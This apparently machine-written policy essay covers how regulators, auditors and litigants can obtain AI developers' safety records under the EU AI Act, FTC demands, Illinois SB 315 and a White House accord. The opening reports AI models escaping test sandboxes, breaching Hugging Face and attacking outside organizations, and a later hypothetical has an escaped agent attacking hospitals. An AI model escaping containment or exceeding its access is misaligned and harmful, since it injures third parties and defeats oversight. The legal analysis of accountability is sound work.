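In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise.

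OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The documents seem to have lacked detail. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organizations.

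A formal request is more useful here than a voluntary one because a company can be fined for a misleading answer. But the AI Office can only ask about incidents it knows of. Soares reports that OpenAI never filed the report the Act required after its models escaped testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Office's independent scientific advisers have also warned that many incidents may go unreported.

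Illinois might not have received a report about the Hugging Face breach even if its law had been in force. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have disputed that the breach met this definition on nearly every point.

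### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly" does not apply to testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

A Commission official said the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Tech Policy Press that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training until the model is retired.

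Scannell has the better argument about a model a company never releases, because the Act centers on placing products on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission's position is stronger for a model the developer later sells, because the Commission can then say it is checking how the company managed the risks of a product on the European market. Records of earlier tests are plainly relevant to that.

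The exemption also gives developers little reason to refuse the August questions about models already on sale. But a company could describe its released model fully and treat everything about an experimental one as outside the law's scope.

As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected a decision in December or January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the companies may raise the dispute over testing first.

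### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

American regulators can also demand records under general consumer protection law. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and called for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an Axios report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also planned to question other AI organizations. On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

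A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand for records. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the FTC is not confined to catastrophic risks. It can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's test results, which is close to what the Raines want to know. But the FTC generally has to keep the material confidential and may close an investigation without publishing what it learned.

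### The White House accord and a draft federal law

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments for outside audits. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing what the auditors should check.

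The accord could bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois law does. But a developer that limits an auditor's access under the accord breaks a promise rather than a statute. The FTC might treat breaking a public promise as deceptive, but the agency would have to prove that the promise misled customers.

Two federal legislators from different parties have proposed mandatory audits in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, large developers would have to hire auditors called "independent verification organizations", which the federal government would license and oversee. Virginia has enacted a law directing officials to study a similar system.

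| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the developer | Penalty for refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Up to $1 million at first, if the refusal breaches the audit duty |
| EU AI Act | In force; powers since August 2026 | The AI Office or its experts | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
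| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor the developer hires | None of its own |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | A federally licensed auditor the developer hires | None yet, as it is not law |

An Illinois auditor that approves a bad report risks mainly its reputation. If auditors were licensed, it could also lose the right to do such work.

### Getting an audit report in discovery

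A claimant can ask for an audit report by name, and producing one report costs the developer very little. The published descriptions of the redactions also indicate what is missing. Illinois's public-records exemptions should not block the request, because they limit what the state must release and do not apply to demands made to the developer.

Relevance is a bigger obstacle. An audit of catastrophic risks may contain nothing about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. A judge could refuse to order its release in a lawsuit over those responses, as the judge in *Lokken* did with records about UnitedHealth's other algorithms. The audit's section on internal controls might still be relevant if it reported, for example, that managers routinely overruled the safety team.

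Developers would struggle to claim privilege over the mandatory report, since the law requires it whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. They may have more success claiming it over a trial audit, which Levi and colleagues suggest companies consider before 2028 to find and fix problems. If lawyers direct the trial audit so that they can give legal advice, claimants may never see its results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) advises companies to review the role of privilege in their audits and warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation.

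A claimant could also subpoena the auditor. A confidentiality agreement with the developer does not by itself block a subpoena, but the auditor may have few records to hand over if the developer did not let it keep copies.

The report's date can matter as much as its findings. Suppose an auditor reports to a developer in March that nobody has tested its latest model for a certain danger, and the model causes that kind of harm in June. The claimant may be able to use the report to show that the developer had been warned, even if a judge will not accept it as proof that the auditor was right. The Raines have no such report to show that the developer was warned.

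Plaintiffs may also be able to obtain what a developer has told regulators. In *Lokken*, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of government investigations into its use of AI. Someone suing OpenAI could similarly ask for relevant documents that the company gave the FTC. In Europe, a developer has its own replies to the AI Office at its disposal, so a court could order it to disclose them under the product liability directive if they are relevant and the claim is plausible.

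### Reports that help a case survive dismissal

A published report can give claimants facts for their complaint, even before discovery. A lawsuit over self-driving cars gives some idea of how. In October 2023 a vehicle run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The full account came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit.

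In March 2025, a federal judge let key claims by investors proceed in *Shamoon v. GM*. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the judge compared Cruise's public statements with what it had to tell regulators. The gaps between the two were enough to allege both that the public statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind.

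The judge also ruled that investors could not sue over the company's description of its cars as "fully driverless", which they would have taken to mean only that no safety driver was on board. But they could sue over its claim of "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines that term. A court could likewise check an AI developer's claim to follow its published framework against the framework itself.

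The case concerned losses to investors, and the ruling decided only what they had adequately alleged. A user injured by a chatbot would have to show a different kind of harm. Still, a public audit report describing a broken promise would give such a user better material for a complaint than the "information and belief" the Raines had to rely on.

### When a statutory breach helps prove fault or defect

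A claimant who cannot sue under a statute can often use a breach of it as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and California courts can presume negligence from a violation. In both states, the harm must be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the claimant must belong to the group it protects. SB 315 expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so its ban on private suits should not stop claimants from using a breach of it as evidence of negligence.

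Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can break out of a secure environment, but skips the test for one model, and the auditor reports the omission. An agent running on that model later attacks hospital networks, and 60 patients are seriously injured. A patient who sues in Illinois can argue that the developer violated the Act by not following its framework, and that the Act addresses exactly this kind of harm.

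The patient still has to prove causation. The developer could argue that the model would have passed the test, or that it would have released the model anyway with the same safeguards. If the developer's only breach were publishing its audit summary two weeks late, that breach would not support the patient's claim, because the delay did not cause the attack.

The same breach can support a product liability claim. Under the Restatement of Products Liability, an influential summary of American law, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. A developer would reply that SB 315 regulates how a company manages risk and sets no standard for the model itself. That objection is fair for most of the Act's duties, but it is weaker when a developer promises a particular safeguard in its framework and releases a model without it.

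In the EU, breach of a mandatory safety rule can trigger a presumption that a product is defective, and a court might accept the AI Act's duties on systemic risk as such rules. Gori notes that the manufacturer of an escaped agent can argue that the product left its control against the company's will. Gori asks whether that claim should be enough, or whether someone should assess what the company did to prevent the escape. Records of how the developer had secured the test would be the best evidence on that question, so courts have good reason to order their disclosure before accepting the defense.

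### Whether passing an audit protects a developer

SB 315 does not shield developers from liability. A developer can show a jury a favorable audit report, but the claimant can answer that the auditor checked only compliance with the company's own framework. The Restatement similarly treats compliance with safety rules in general as relevant to whether a product was defective, but not as conclusive.

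A developer also would not avoid liability merely by showing that its competitors had the same practices. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios either. The federal appeals court held the company liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

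A clean audit will probably help most when the claimant alleges that the developer ignored its own rules. It will help much less if the rules were poor or the injury was unrelated to the risks the auditor examined.

### Too few auditors, and who pays them

The shortage of outside experts, which can delay lawsuits, also affects audits. SB 315 requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. This excludes firms that know only accounting, but it also leaves fewer auditors to choose from. The accord's six companies are looking for auditors at the same time.

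Regulators are also short of staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies receiving the first requests. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but it will compete with developers for them.

SB 315's payment rules address only part of the conflict of interest. A developer cannot pay more for a favorable result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the report, which gives an auditor that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

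Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

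Rechecks would be harder for AI because judging a developer's internal controls is far more complex than measuring smoke from a chimney. But Illinois could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund even if rechecks remained difficult. The Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. The draft federal law's licensing system would address incompetence and outright dishonesty, but if developers could choose among licensed auditors, the auditors would still depend on them for business.

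### Whether federal law could override Illinois

The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and an executive order in June 2026 favored voluntary cooperation over "overly burdensome regulation". Wilson Sonsini considers SB 315 more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws because it requires audits. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

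Developers may also object to publishing the reports. Pao and colleagues discuss a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI appealed, so the ruling offers only modest support for Illinois.

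SB 315 offers developers a way to avoid two sets of audits. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document imposes equivalent or stricter requirements, Illinois can let developers comply with the federal standard instead. Violating that standard then counts as violating the Illinois Act. The White House accord probably does not qualify, because the federal standard must require audits and the accord is voluntary. A federal law modeled on the Great American AI Act might qualify.

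Congress could instead override state audit laws without requiring anything as strict. The effect on lawsuits would depend on the federal law's wording. Many federal safety laws state that compliance does not excuse a company from liability under state law, but courts sometimes reject state claims despite such a clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court did so in a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. If a federal AI law gave developers a similar choice among safeguards, a court could dismiss a claim that they chose badly, and the claimant would lose access to the test records.
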